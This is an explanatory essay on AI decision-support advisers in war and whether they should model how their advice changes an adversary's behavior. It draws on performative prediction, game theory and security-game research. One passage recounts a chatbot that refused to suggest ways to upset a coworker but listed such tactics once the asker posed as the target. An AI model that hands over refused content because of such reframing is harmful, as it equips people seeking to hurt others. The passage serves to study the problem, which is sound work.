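# Should advisory AI model how its own recommendations change an adversary's behavior?

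## How can advice change what an adversary does?

An AI decision-support system is software that sorts through information about a situation and proposes what to do, while a person makes the decision. Armed forces now use such systems in war, where their use involves three parties. The adviser is the AI system, which recommends actions or supplies forecasts. The user is the person or organisation that receives the advice and chooses what to do. The adversary is a party that can adapt its behavior and whose aims conflict at least partly with the user's.

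An adviser usually forecasts what the adversary will do and then looks for the user's best move against that forecast. But the adversary may change its plans if it sees the advice, guesses it, or merely hears that the user has an adviser, and the forecast then fails because somebody acted on it. This problem does not arise with weather forecasts, because a storm does not move when someone plans around it.

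### What decision-support systems do today

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the American military by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an illustrative example from targeting. Analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by local residents, then returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. On learning that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) sort the tasks that governments and vendors propose for such software into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, though they found that products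 often fit more than one category.

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed and the US government owns. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Stanley also said that Maven had more than 50,000 users. In October, Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that a new licence had opened the system to every Marine Corps command. A newer project, Agent Network, comes closer to giving advice. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems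 and give commanders options within seconds, but the software does not select or strike targets by itself.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways question the value of that last assurance because the system has already framed the choice before a human considers it. Their concern is human control, but it also applies to adversaries. The more closely users follow their adviser, the more an adversary can learn about them by studying the adviser.

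In a 2025 US Air Force experiment covered by Breaking Defense (2025), AI tools produced 10 plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the AI plans would not have worked. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in a later round that year, the systems needed less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The plans took account of risk, fuel, timing and routing. A plan can account for all of these and still be the one the enemy expects, and a high viability score does not show what will happen once an enemy has seen a few dozen such plans carried out.

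### A convoy and two roads

In a hypothetical example, a convoy must reach a base by a north road or a south road. If it avoids an ambush, it gains 10 on the north road, which is quicker, and 8 on the south road. If it is ambushed, it gains 0. The ambusher has one team and covers one road each day.

| | Ambush on north road | Ambush on south road |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy goes north | 0 | 10 |
| Convoy goes south | 8 | 0 |

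Of the past ambushes, 70% were on the south road. An adviser that uses this record as its forecast calculates an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 for the north road and 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.4 for the south, so it recommends north. The calculation gives the same result tomorrow, so the adviser always recommends north. This advice is response-blind, meaning it treats the adversary's behavior as fixed, usually as past data show it. If the ambusher predicts the advice and moves the team to the north road, the convoy's gain falls from the expected 7 to 0.

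The arithmetic was correct and the 70% was accurate, but it described an ambusher facing convoys that did not yet always go north. The adviser applied it to convoys that always do. Response-aware advice would start from a model of how the adversary will react to the advice, or to the rule that produces it.

### Four routes from the advice to the adversary

The ambusher might learn the route by watching the road. After seeing lorries go north for a week, it moves north too, without needing to know how the route was chosen. Keeping the advice secret does not prevent this, because the adversary is reacting to the action taken.

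Secrecy matters more when the adversary can see the advice, through a leak, an intercepted order or a source that both sides can consult. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an extreme case in which an AI must give a defender and an attacker the same advice because it cannot tell them apart. In their everyday example, the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but when they posed as the target and asked what a hostile coworker might try, it listed tactics with examples. They worry that an attacker could copy tactics from the list. An attacker could also use the list to work out what the target will not be watching for.

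Even if the message stays secret, the ambusher may be able to predict it from knowledge of the adviser. This is easy in the convoy case. The ambusher knows where past ambushes happened because it carried them out, and it can guess that a routing program will favour the quick road when the ambushes cluster on the other one. With a more complicated adviser, the adversary might try to run a copy, which Mattsson and colleagues list as a possible extension of their model. This is plausible because military systems rely in part on commercial models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note, for example, that Claude is reportedly part of Maven. An outsider's copy would lack the user's classified data and instructions, so its predictions would be rough, but they may be good enough when there are only two roads. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that a system trained to prefer decisions "coherent with existing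 doctrine" may do badly against irregular tactics. The same training would presumably make the system easier to predict for anyone who has read the doctrine.

An adversary may also change course simply because it knows that an adviser exists, whatever the adviser recommends. The ambusher might feed the routing program false sightings, or leave the roads alone and attack the building that houses the computer. An attack of the second kind may have happened in March 2026, when Iranian drones or missiles hit three of Amazon's cloud data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that the US military ran some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including Claude for some intelligence functions. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was deliberate and was meant to identify the role such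 centres played in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. At the end of the month, Iranian state media named a dozen American technology companies as targets, including Palantir, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. Stanley interpreted the strikes as an attempt to compete by controlling "the means of AI production".

The episode is only suggestive evidence for this route. The stated motive comes from one side's news agency. The same data centres served banks and delivery apps, which would have made them attractive targets anyway, and when Kahn wrote, it was unknown whether the strikes had affected any military computing. The reasoning behind the route is better supported than the example. Mattsson and colleagues assume in part of their analysis that the attacker knows whether an AI is present, and they show that this knowledge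 can change the attacker's best choice.

In practice the routes overlap. A long enough series of actions reveals the rule behind them, so an ambusher who starts by watching lorries may eventually be able to predict what the adviser will recommend.

### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

A prediction can change the behavior it predicts, a problem sociologists described long before AI advisers existed. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumor that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false account of a situation that causes new behavior, which then makes the account true. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. A footnote describes the opposite case, a "suicidal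 prophecy", which later writers call self-defeating because it changes people's behavior so much that the predicted event does not happen.

The convoy's forecast that most ambushes would be in the south was accurate until the convoy acted on it. An adversary's reaction can also make a forecast more likely to come true. In one of Merton's examples, representatives of two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side counters the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. An adviser that forecasts an attack could start the same spiral if its user mobilises and the adversary sees the mobilisation as a threat.

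Merton added that the prophet will then cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. An AI adviser's record can be misread in the same way, if a prediction that helped cause its own outcome is taken as accurate. A correct warning can also be mistaken for a false alarm if the adviser warns of an attack, the user reinforces the base, and the adversary calls the attack off in response.

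Not all uncertainty about an adversary comes from ignorance. Probasco and colleagues compare the question "Where will the enemies move?" with guessing an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. They use the toss of a fair coin to illustrate uncertainty that no amount of data can remove. Unlike a coin, though, an opponent can react to a forecast. A player who learns that the opponent expects rock, and will therefore play paper, switches to scissors. Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for the general case, in which using a prediction changes the outcomes it is about.

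### The vocabulary of games

Game theory provides terms for reasoning about an opponent who is also reasoning about you. It studies how the choices of several agents together produce outcomes, including some that none of them may have intended, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out. A game lists the players, each player's available strategies, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. The table above shows the convoy's half of such a game.

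A best response is the action that serves a player best, given what the others do. If the ambush is in the south, the convoy's best response is to go north, and the ambusher's best response to that is to move north too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The convoy game has no Nash equilibrium in which each side settles on one road. Once the ambusher has moved north, the convoy does better in the south, but then the ambusher does better there too, which makes the north the better road for the convoy again.

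If the adviser predicts an ambusher who predicts the adviser, the reasoning can go on forever. Game theory resolves this regress with a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions at random with set probabilities. For example, the commander might roll a die each morning and go south on a five or a six (the odds here are only illustrative). The convoy game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, at which neither side can gain by thinking one step further about what the other expects.

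If the ambusher loses exactly what the convoy gains, the game is zero-sum. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the highest average payoff that one player can guarantee by choosing the right mix of actions, which is also the lowest average to which the other can hold that player. Mattsson and colleagues work mostly with zero-sum games because they can define precisely what it means to help the defender or the attacker in such games, but they do not think most real conflicts are zero-sum. For instance, two states can both benefit from avoiding a war.

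The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. An ambusher who has watched the road for months, or stolen the routing software, is in the follower's position. If the leader's strategy is mixed, meaning it chooses among routes at random, the follower knows the probability of each route but not which one was chosen that day. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) takes the leader's best strategy in such a game as the goal for a player who receives machine-learned advice, and cites the use of these games in security as a practical reason.

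### Whether the adviser belongs in its own model

Every adviser that forecasts an adversary has some model of the adversary. The response-blind adviser for the convoy has a very simple one, the number 0.7. So the dispute is about whether an adviser's model should include the effect of its own advice, rather than whether to model the adversary at all.

An adviser can sometimes anticipate an adversary's reactions without modeling itself. A chess program searches through the opponent's replies to each possible move without any description of itself, because those replies depend on the position on the board. An adviser could treat the adversary's reactions to the user's visible moves in the same way. It has to include itself in its model when the adversary reads the advice, predicts it, or reacts to the adviser's presence.

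Let *s* be the road the ambusher covers and *u*(*a*, *s*) the convoy's payoff for taking road *a*. A response-blind adviser picks the road that maximises the sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), where *p*(*s*) is a forecast that stays the same whatever the adviser recommends. A response-aware adviser compares rules for giving advice, using for each rule *r* the probability *p*(*s* | *r*) that the ambusher covers road *s* if the adviser follows *r*. In the convoy's records, *p*(south) is 0.7. Under the rule "always north", the probability of a southern ambush is 0 if the ambusher predicts the rule, and still 0.7 if the ambusher has no means of noticing it and no other reason to change. The adviser can't tell from these records which case holds, because they predate the rule.

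## What happens when a prediction changes its own outcome?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct public forecasts of the economy are impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people do and so change the economy it described (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). If he was right, an adviser also could never give a probability of attack that was still correct after the user had acted on it and the adversary had reacted.

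### Why a public forecast can still come true

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can come true even though people react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts that year. All three concluded that a public prediction can come true if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

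Let *ŷ* be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and let *R*(*ŷ*) be the share the candidate wins after voters have read it. Some voters join the likely winner and others rally to the underdog, so *R*(*ŷ*) may lie above or below *ŷ*. The forecast comes true if *R*(*ŷ*) = *ŷ*. Because the candidate's share must also lie between 0 and 1, the gap *R*(*ŷ*) − *ŷ* is zero or positive when the forecast is 0 and zero or negative when it is 1. The gap changes without jumping as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, so it must be exactly zero for some forecast. That forecast is a fixed point of *R*, a value the function returns unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several quantities at once.

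The proof doesn't show how to find the right forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast, because a half-believed forecast has a different fixed point from a fully believed one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. An adviser in a conflict has a harder task than an economist because the adversary has good reason to hide how it would react.

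### A forecast that draws guards

Suppose an adviser forecasts the probability θ that someone will attack a depot on a given night, and the user posts guards in proportion to θ. The guards deter attackers, so the true probability of an attack becomes 0.8 − *b*θ, or 0 if that is negative. The number *b* measures how strongly the guards deter attackers.

The adviser first trains on records from before there were any guards, when attacks came on 80% of nights, and forecasts 0.8. If *b* = 0.5, the guards posted in response cut attacks to 40% of nights. The adviser retrains on the new records and forecasts 0.4, the user sends some of the guards home, and attacks rise to 60% of nights. With further retraining, the forecasts go 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and converge to 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533, where the forecast matches the frequency of attacks.

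If *b* = 1.2, a forecast of 0.8 brings out enough guards to stop all attacks. The retrained adviser then forecasts 0, the guards leave, and attacks return to 80%, so the cycle repeats forever. The 1954 argument guarantees that a correct forecast exists. Here it is 0.8/2.2, or about 0.364, and an adviser who knew *b* could calculate it. Retraining will not find it, even if the adviser starts close by. From 0.4, the forecast would move to 0.32, then 0.416, then 0.301, landing further from the correct value each time.

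### The general theory

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) states this problem in machine-learning terms. Here θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. The paper replaces that distribution with a distribution map *D*(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that appear after someone deploys the model θ. In the guard example, *D*(θ) is an attack with probability 0.8 − *b*θ.

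A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) sets the penalty for model θ on a data point *z*. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a model can be best in two senses. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this one produces, so retraining it changes nothing. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. Neither property implies the other.

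Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the world reacts to the model. If two models lie a distance *d* apart, the distributions they produce lie at most ε*d* apart in Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The constant β caps how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes, which limits how much new data can shift the model. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the model varies, and the higher it is, the less new data shift the best model.

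A change of size *d* in the model therefore changes the data by at most ε*d*, and retraining on that data changes the model again by at most ε*d*β/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round changes the model less than the one before. For squared error, (*y* − θ)², both β and γ equal 2. For a yes-or-no outcome, the distance between two distributions is the difference in probability, so ε = *b* and the condition becomes *b* < 1. With *b* = 0.5, each round halves the distance to the stable forecast, from 0.267 to 0.133 to 0.067. For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues also built an example in which it fails and retraining never settles.

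### The most accurate forecast and the most useful one

In this example, *b* is still 0.5, an attack costs the user 10, and a guard costs 2θ a night, where θ = 1 is a full guard. The user's expected cost is 10 × (0.8 − 0.5θ) + 2θ = 8 − 3θ.

| Forecast θ | True probability of attack | Average squared error | User's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.8000 | 8.00 |
| 0.525 | 0.538 | 0.2488 | 6.43 |
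| 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.2489 | 6.40 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.7000 | 5.00 |

The stable forecast, 0.533, matches the frequency of attacks. The forecast with the lowest squared error is slightly lower, because fewer guards raise the frequency of attacks further above 50%, which makes them easier to predict. The user does best with a forecast of 1, even though attacks then occur on only 30% of nights.

A good adviser can still be honest. In the example, one number both describes the attacks and sets the size of the guard, which gives the adviser a motive to distort the description. If the adviser can recommend a full guard and separately forecast a 30% chance of attack given a full guard, both statements are sound. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, suggests similarly that a bank whose high interest rates push borrowers into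 default could predict the risk of default at each rate.

Having the adviser minimise the user's costs instead of squared error does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose it does this but still treats the probability of attack as fixed. Guards in this example work only by deterring attacks, so the adviser counts their expense but no benefit and recommends none. The attack rate stays at 80%, the new records match the old ones, and retraining gives the same advice. The recommendation is stable even though it is the worst in the table.

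Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. Stability can be confirmed from existing records by retraining the model and checking whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to confirm because those records generally contain no information about what would follow from a different model, just as the depot's records contain no nights with a full guard.

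Under some conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* caps how fast the loss changes with the data and γ measures the loss's curvature. The theorem requires some curvature, but the user's cost here is linear in θ, so γ is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

### Simultaneous players and leaders

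Both ideas have counterparts in game theory. A stable adviser's model is the best response to the behavior that the model itself produces in the adversary. If the adversary is also responding as well as it can, the two are in a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution for games in which players move at the same time. An optimal adviser acts like the leader in a Stackelberg game, choosing the model that gives it the lowest loss after the adversary reacts. The leader's loss is never higher than at a stable point, since it could always choose that point, but how much lower it is depends on the game.

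Perdomo and colleagues showed that this correspondence is exact for strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects adapt to get a better result. A bank publishes a rule for granting loans. Each applicant then changes the details the rule depends on, weighing the benefit of a better score against the effort or expense of changing them. The bank's Stackelberg solution is the classifier with the lowest performative risk. If the applicants' response meets the condition on ε, retraining also brings the bank close to that solution.

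In the simulation, which used real credit records, applicants could alter some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. The penalty for a change grew with the square of its size, so applicants shifted each alterable feature in proportion to the weight the bank gave it. These changes made no applicant more likely to repay. The applicants' response is mildly hostile but very smooth, because a small change in the bank's weights produces a small change in every application.

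Much of the field's evidence combines real records with an invented reaction in this way. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that built a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording the effects of each. They also link the subject to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier mislabel it. The attack depends on the deployed model, so it also defines a distribution map. The standard defence, training the model on attacked examples, is therefore a form of retraining.

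### What an adversary breaks

An adversary who plays a best response will often switch abruptly from one action to another. Suppose that a single attacker strikes whenever the depot has less than half its full guard, and otherwise stays at home. The probability of attack is then 1 for any forecast below ½ and 0 for any forecast of ½ or more. The example comes from Perdomo and colleagues, with the depot story added. Retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0, and no stable forecast exists. The 1954 argument also fails, because the probability of attack jumps past the point where it would have equaled the forecast. No value of ε describes such an attacker, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast near ½ can move the probability from 1 to 0.

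The user can cause a jump too. A commander might double the guard only when the forecast passes 30%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that discontinuous maps are common wherever people decide how to act by comparing a prediction with a threshold. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counselors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cutoff.

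A large population can respond gradually to an incentive even if each member switches abruptly. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) models agents who each choose the action with the greatest benefit after subtracting a private cost that varies between agents. In the paper's running example, workers decide whether to acquire a skill, given an employer's hiring threshold. Because their costs differ, the share who acquire it changes gradually with the incentive. The employer can estimate the spread of costs by trying several thresholds and counting how many workers respond to each.

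The guard example with *b* = 0.5 could arise from a pool of would-be attackers, one of whom gets an opportunity each night. Of these, 30% attack even against a full guard, 20% never attack, and the remaining 50% have breaking points spread evenly between no guard and a full one. The probability of an attack each night is then 0.8 − 0.5θ. The smoothness assumption is therefore reasonable for burglars or fraudsters, who are many and act separately, but much less reasonable for one enemy headquarters. An adviser who doesn't know the headquarters' breaking point may well produce a smooth forecast, but the headquarters will still switch all at once.

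### Forecasting at random

If no single forecast is right, an adviser can choose among several at random. Perdomo proved that this restores a form of accuracy called calibration, however abruptly the outcome reacts to the forecast. Calibration means, for example, that the event happens about 30% of the time when the forecast is 30%. The method uses an existing algorithm that stays calibrated over many rounds, even when an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The adviser runs the algorithm for *n* rounds against the real population, saves the forecasting rule from each round, and then picks one of the saved rules at random for each new forecast. With a suitable algorithm, the calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

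In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast. It is *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 if *p* is higher, so every fixed forecast is wrong. A forecaster who flips a coin between 0.5 and a number barely above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel. But Perdomo shows that being right on average has little value here, since the coin-flipper's squared error is about 0.25, practically the highest possible in this example, while a fixed forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01.

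The depot does no better. If the adviser alternates at random between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.50, the single attacker strikes after every 0.49 and never after a 0.50. Attacks come on half of all nights and the average forecast is 49.5%, so the adviser looks well calibrated unless the two forecasts are checked separately. At the earlier prices, the user pays about 6 a night, while a steady half guard would have prevented every attack for 1 a night.

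### Mixtures, memory and several players

Other recent work applies randomisation to whole models. In a performatively stable mixture, the deployer picks a model at random with fixed probabilities, and no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds such mixtures for any distribution map, including discontinuous ones, provided the loss is convex. Earlier work had already dropped the restrictions on the map, but the new algorithm needs exponentially fewer deployments. In a conflict, this reduction could matter more than the theorem, because during each deployment the user follows untested advice and finds out how the adversary responds.

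Even when a stable point exists, it may be very hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) studies models that forecast a list of numbers *x* when the outcome is *g*(*x*). Under its loss, squared error in a slightly different form, the stable points are exactly the fixed points of *g*. These are easy to find when *x* is a single number, as with 0.364 above, but finding one for a long list can be computationally hard even when *g* is continuous and the loss is very well behaved. The easy cases are those where ε is small enough for retraining to converge.

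All of this assumes that the population reacts fully to the newest model and forgets earlier ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues, following work by Brown and others, describe extensions with memory, in which the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the model. In a simple version, only part of the population reacts each time. This can help the adviser, because retraining can settle against a slow adversary when it would fail against a quick one. With the strong deterrent, *b* = 1.2, retraining swung between 0.8 and 0. If half of the attackers respond to the current guard while the other half carry on as before, the forecasts run 0.8, 0.4, 0.36, 0.364 and settle at the correct value.

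The adversary may also have an adviser that retrains. The same survey covers models with several deployers, such as competing banks, whose choices jointly shape the data. Narang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium in these models. In the first, each side's model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. In the second, a Nash equilibrium, each side also accounts for how changing its own model would change those data. Piliouras and Yu found conditions under which such systems converge, and others under which they become chaotic.

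In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) comes closer to a military adversary by studying policies, which choose a series of actions over time, in an environment that changes with the policy. Mandal notes that the usual smoothness assumptions fail when several agents keep playing best responses to one another. Mixing policies helps less here than mixing models does in ordinary prediction. Mandal's method reaches local stability in any environment, however abruptly it changes, meaning roughly that no small adjustment to the policy would help. Global stability, where no other policy would do better, is harder to reach. With several players, Mandal obtains it only for a version of potential games, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing strategy. An ordinary potential game with finitely many strategies always has an equilibrium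 in which nobody randomises. The game between the convoy and the ambusher has no such equilibrium, so it is not a potential game of this kind.

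## When does the adversary's knowledge of the advice change the best advice?

Morgenstern returned to the problem in the 1944 book on game theory he wrote with the mathematician John von Neumann. One of their examples came from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, has missed the train and hires a railway carriage to chase it. The Dover train stops at Canterbury on the way, so each man has to pick a station. Holmes would rather go to Dover, but Moriarty can guess that and go there too, so perhaps Holmes should get off at Canterbury. Moriarty can guess that as well, and each further step of "he thinks that I think" reverses the answer, with no last step.

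### How equilibrium ends the regress

Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* recounts how von Neumann and Morgenstern scored each outcome. Holmes gets −100 if both men choose the same station, because Moriarty kills him there. He gets 50 if he reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury, and 0 if he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, because he is alive but still in England. Moriarty's scores are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

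If Holmes goes to Dover with probability *p*, his average score is −100*p* when Moriarty goes to Dover and 150*p* − 100 when Moriarty waits at Canterbury. Both averages equal −40 at *p* = 0.4. At any other *p*, one average is below −40, and Moriarty can pick that station. By the same calculation, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6, which limits Holmes to an average of −40 at either station. The regress stops here because knowing the other man's odds gives neither of them a reason to change his own. Holmes could therefore tell Moriarty his odds before the train left without lowering his average score.

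The book concludes that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead", which is the chance that the two mixes pick the same station. But Holmes's mix does not guarantee that figure. If Moriarty always waited at Canterbury, Holmes would die 60% of the time, and his average score would still be −40 because he would escape to the Continent the rest of the time. A mix guarantees an average score, so an adviser that scores the outcomes badly will guarantee the wrong thing.

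The convoy from the earlier example can use the same method. If it goes north with probability *p*, it gains 10*p* on average when the ambush is in the south and 8(1 − *p*) when the ambush is in the north. Both averages are about 4.44 when *p* = 4/9. To get these odds, the commander could draw one of nine slips of paper each morning, four of them marked "north". The convoy uses the better road less often than the worse one because an ambusher has more to gain by covering it. Going north two times in three would guarantee an average of only 2.67.

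### People who stop after a step or two

Real adversaries may not reason all the way to an equilibrium. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, by Camerer, Ho and Chong, describes players by how many steps of reasoning they take. Step-0 players choose at random. A player who takes *k* steps assumes that everyone else takes fewer, and chooses the best response to them. An average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games. In the related level-k models, each player usually assumes that an opponent takes exactly one step fewer.

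In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford had subjects play 16 games with different payoffs, which they could look up freely, and recorded both their guesses and their searches. Most subjects understood the games and tried to maximise their payoffs, but many departed from equilibrium because they had too simple a model of what the other player would do. In a later survey, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) report that people's first responses to a game often depart from equilibrium in systematic ways, and that models which assume this kind of simplified reasoning often predict those responses better than equilibrium does.

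An adviser could try to exploit this. A one-step ambusher assumes the convoy picks its road by tossing a coin. Covering the north road would then hold the convoy to 4 on average, and covering the south road would hold it to 5, so the ambusher covers the north. A two-step ambusher also covers the north, because it expects a one-step convoy to go there. Against either ambusher, the convoy should go south and gain 8. But in the level-k version, a three-step ambusher expects the convoy to go south and covers that road, so an adviser that mistakes a three-step ambusher for a two-step one gets 0 instead of 8. The 4/9 mix gets 4.44 on average against all of them.

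The model also predicts a northern ambush, but 70% of past ambushes were in the south. An adviser with a good record of this particular ambusher's past choices should probably trust it over a general model of how people play a game for the first time.

### How likely must a leak be?

Suppose the ambusher knows the adviser's rule with probability *q*, and otherwise keeps its habit of covering the south road 70% of the time. "Always north" then yields 7(1 − *q*), since it gains 7 against the habit and nothing against an ambusher who knows the rule. The 4/9 mix yields 40/9 whether or not the ambusher knows. The two strategies yield the same amount at *q* = 23/63, or about 0.37. The adviser should exploit the habit if *q* is lower than this and randomise if it is higher.

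Each extra point of probability on the north road beyond 4/9 gains 4.6 points against an ambusher who follows the habit and loses 8 against one who knows the rule. Those rates stay the same up to "always north", so no compromise between the two rules does better than the better of the two.

The threshold depends on how predictable the ambusher is when it does not know the rule:

| Share of past ambushes on the south road | Gain from "always north" without a leak | Randomise if *q* exceeds |
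|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 7 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.51 |

Exploiting a very predictable adversary is worthwhile even when there is a 50% chance that it has learned the advice. But if the ambusher already covers the south road with its equilibrium probability of 4/9, it has no habit to exploit. "Always north" then gains only 4.44 and the threshold is zero, so any chance of a leak is a reason to randomise.

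### The rule and the draw

At the equilibrium mix, a leak of the rule doesn't reduce the convoy's expected gain, because an ambusher who has read "north with probability 4/9" still has to guess today's road. If the day's draw leaks, the gain falls from 4.44 to 0 because the ambusher knows which road the convoy will take. If the draw leaks on a fraction *d* of days, the average gain is 4.44(1 − *d*), and no other odds improve on it.

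*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) formally makes the same distinction, between committing to a mixed strategy and randomising over which pure strategy to commit to. In the second case, the follower sees the result before moving. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who announces "rock" loses, but a player who announces that they will choose each move with probability one third is no worse off than before. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, committing to the best mix in advance neither hurts nor helps in any two-player zero-sum game.

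An adversary who runs a copy of the adviser learns the rule. The adversary also learns the draw if the adviser always gives its single top recommendation, or if the copy can reproduce the adviser's random numbers. A commander who takes only the odds from the adviser and draws the slip of paper at the gate keeps the draw hidden in both cases.

The ambusher responds to where the lorries go, so the result depends on how often the commander takes each road rather than how often the adviser recommends it. Suppose the commander accepts every recommendation to go north but overrules half of those to go south, because the north road is quicker. The convoy then goes north 13 times in 18, and an ambusher who notices this pattern can hold it to 2.22, half of what it would have secured by following the adviser's mix.

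Leaks can also be partial. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) works through a zero-sum game with four targets and two guards. An attack on target 1 or 2 gives the defender 1 if the target is guarded and −2 if not. An attack on target 3 or 4 gives the defender 2 if it is guarded and −1 if not. Without a leak, the best plan guards targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each, and the defender averages 0.

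Suppose the attacker now learns each day whether target 1 has a guard. If the guards always cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, this reveals the whole deployment, and the defender's average falls to −4/3. Other pairings give every target the same coverage but reveal less, and one of them raises the average to −8/9. The best plan averages −1/3 and also changes the coverage. It always keeps one guard at target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by watching it, and places the other at target 2 five days in nine and at targets 3 and 4 two days in nine each. Xu and colleagues proved that finding such a plan is computationally hard in general, but manageable when information can leak from only a few targets.

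### When it helps to be watched

The user can gain from an observant adversary when the game is not zero-sum, unlike in the cases so far. The payoffs below come from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011), but the story about a border does not. Each cell lists the user's payoff first.

| | Rival mobilises | Rival stands down |
|---|---|---|
| User patrols the border | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
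| User keeps patrols back | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Patrolling gives the user a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so a response-blind adviser recommends it every night, regardless of its forecast. The rival's best response is to mobilise, which leaves the user with a payoff of 1. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The adviser correctly forecasts that the rival will mobilise, so retraining would not change its advice.

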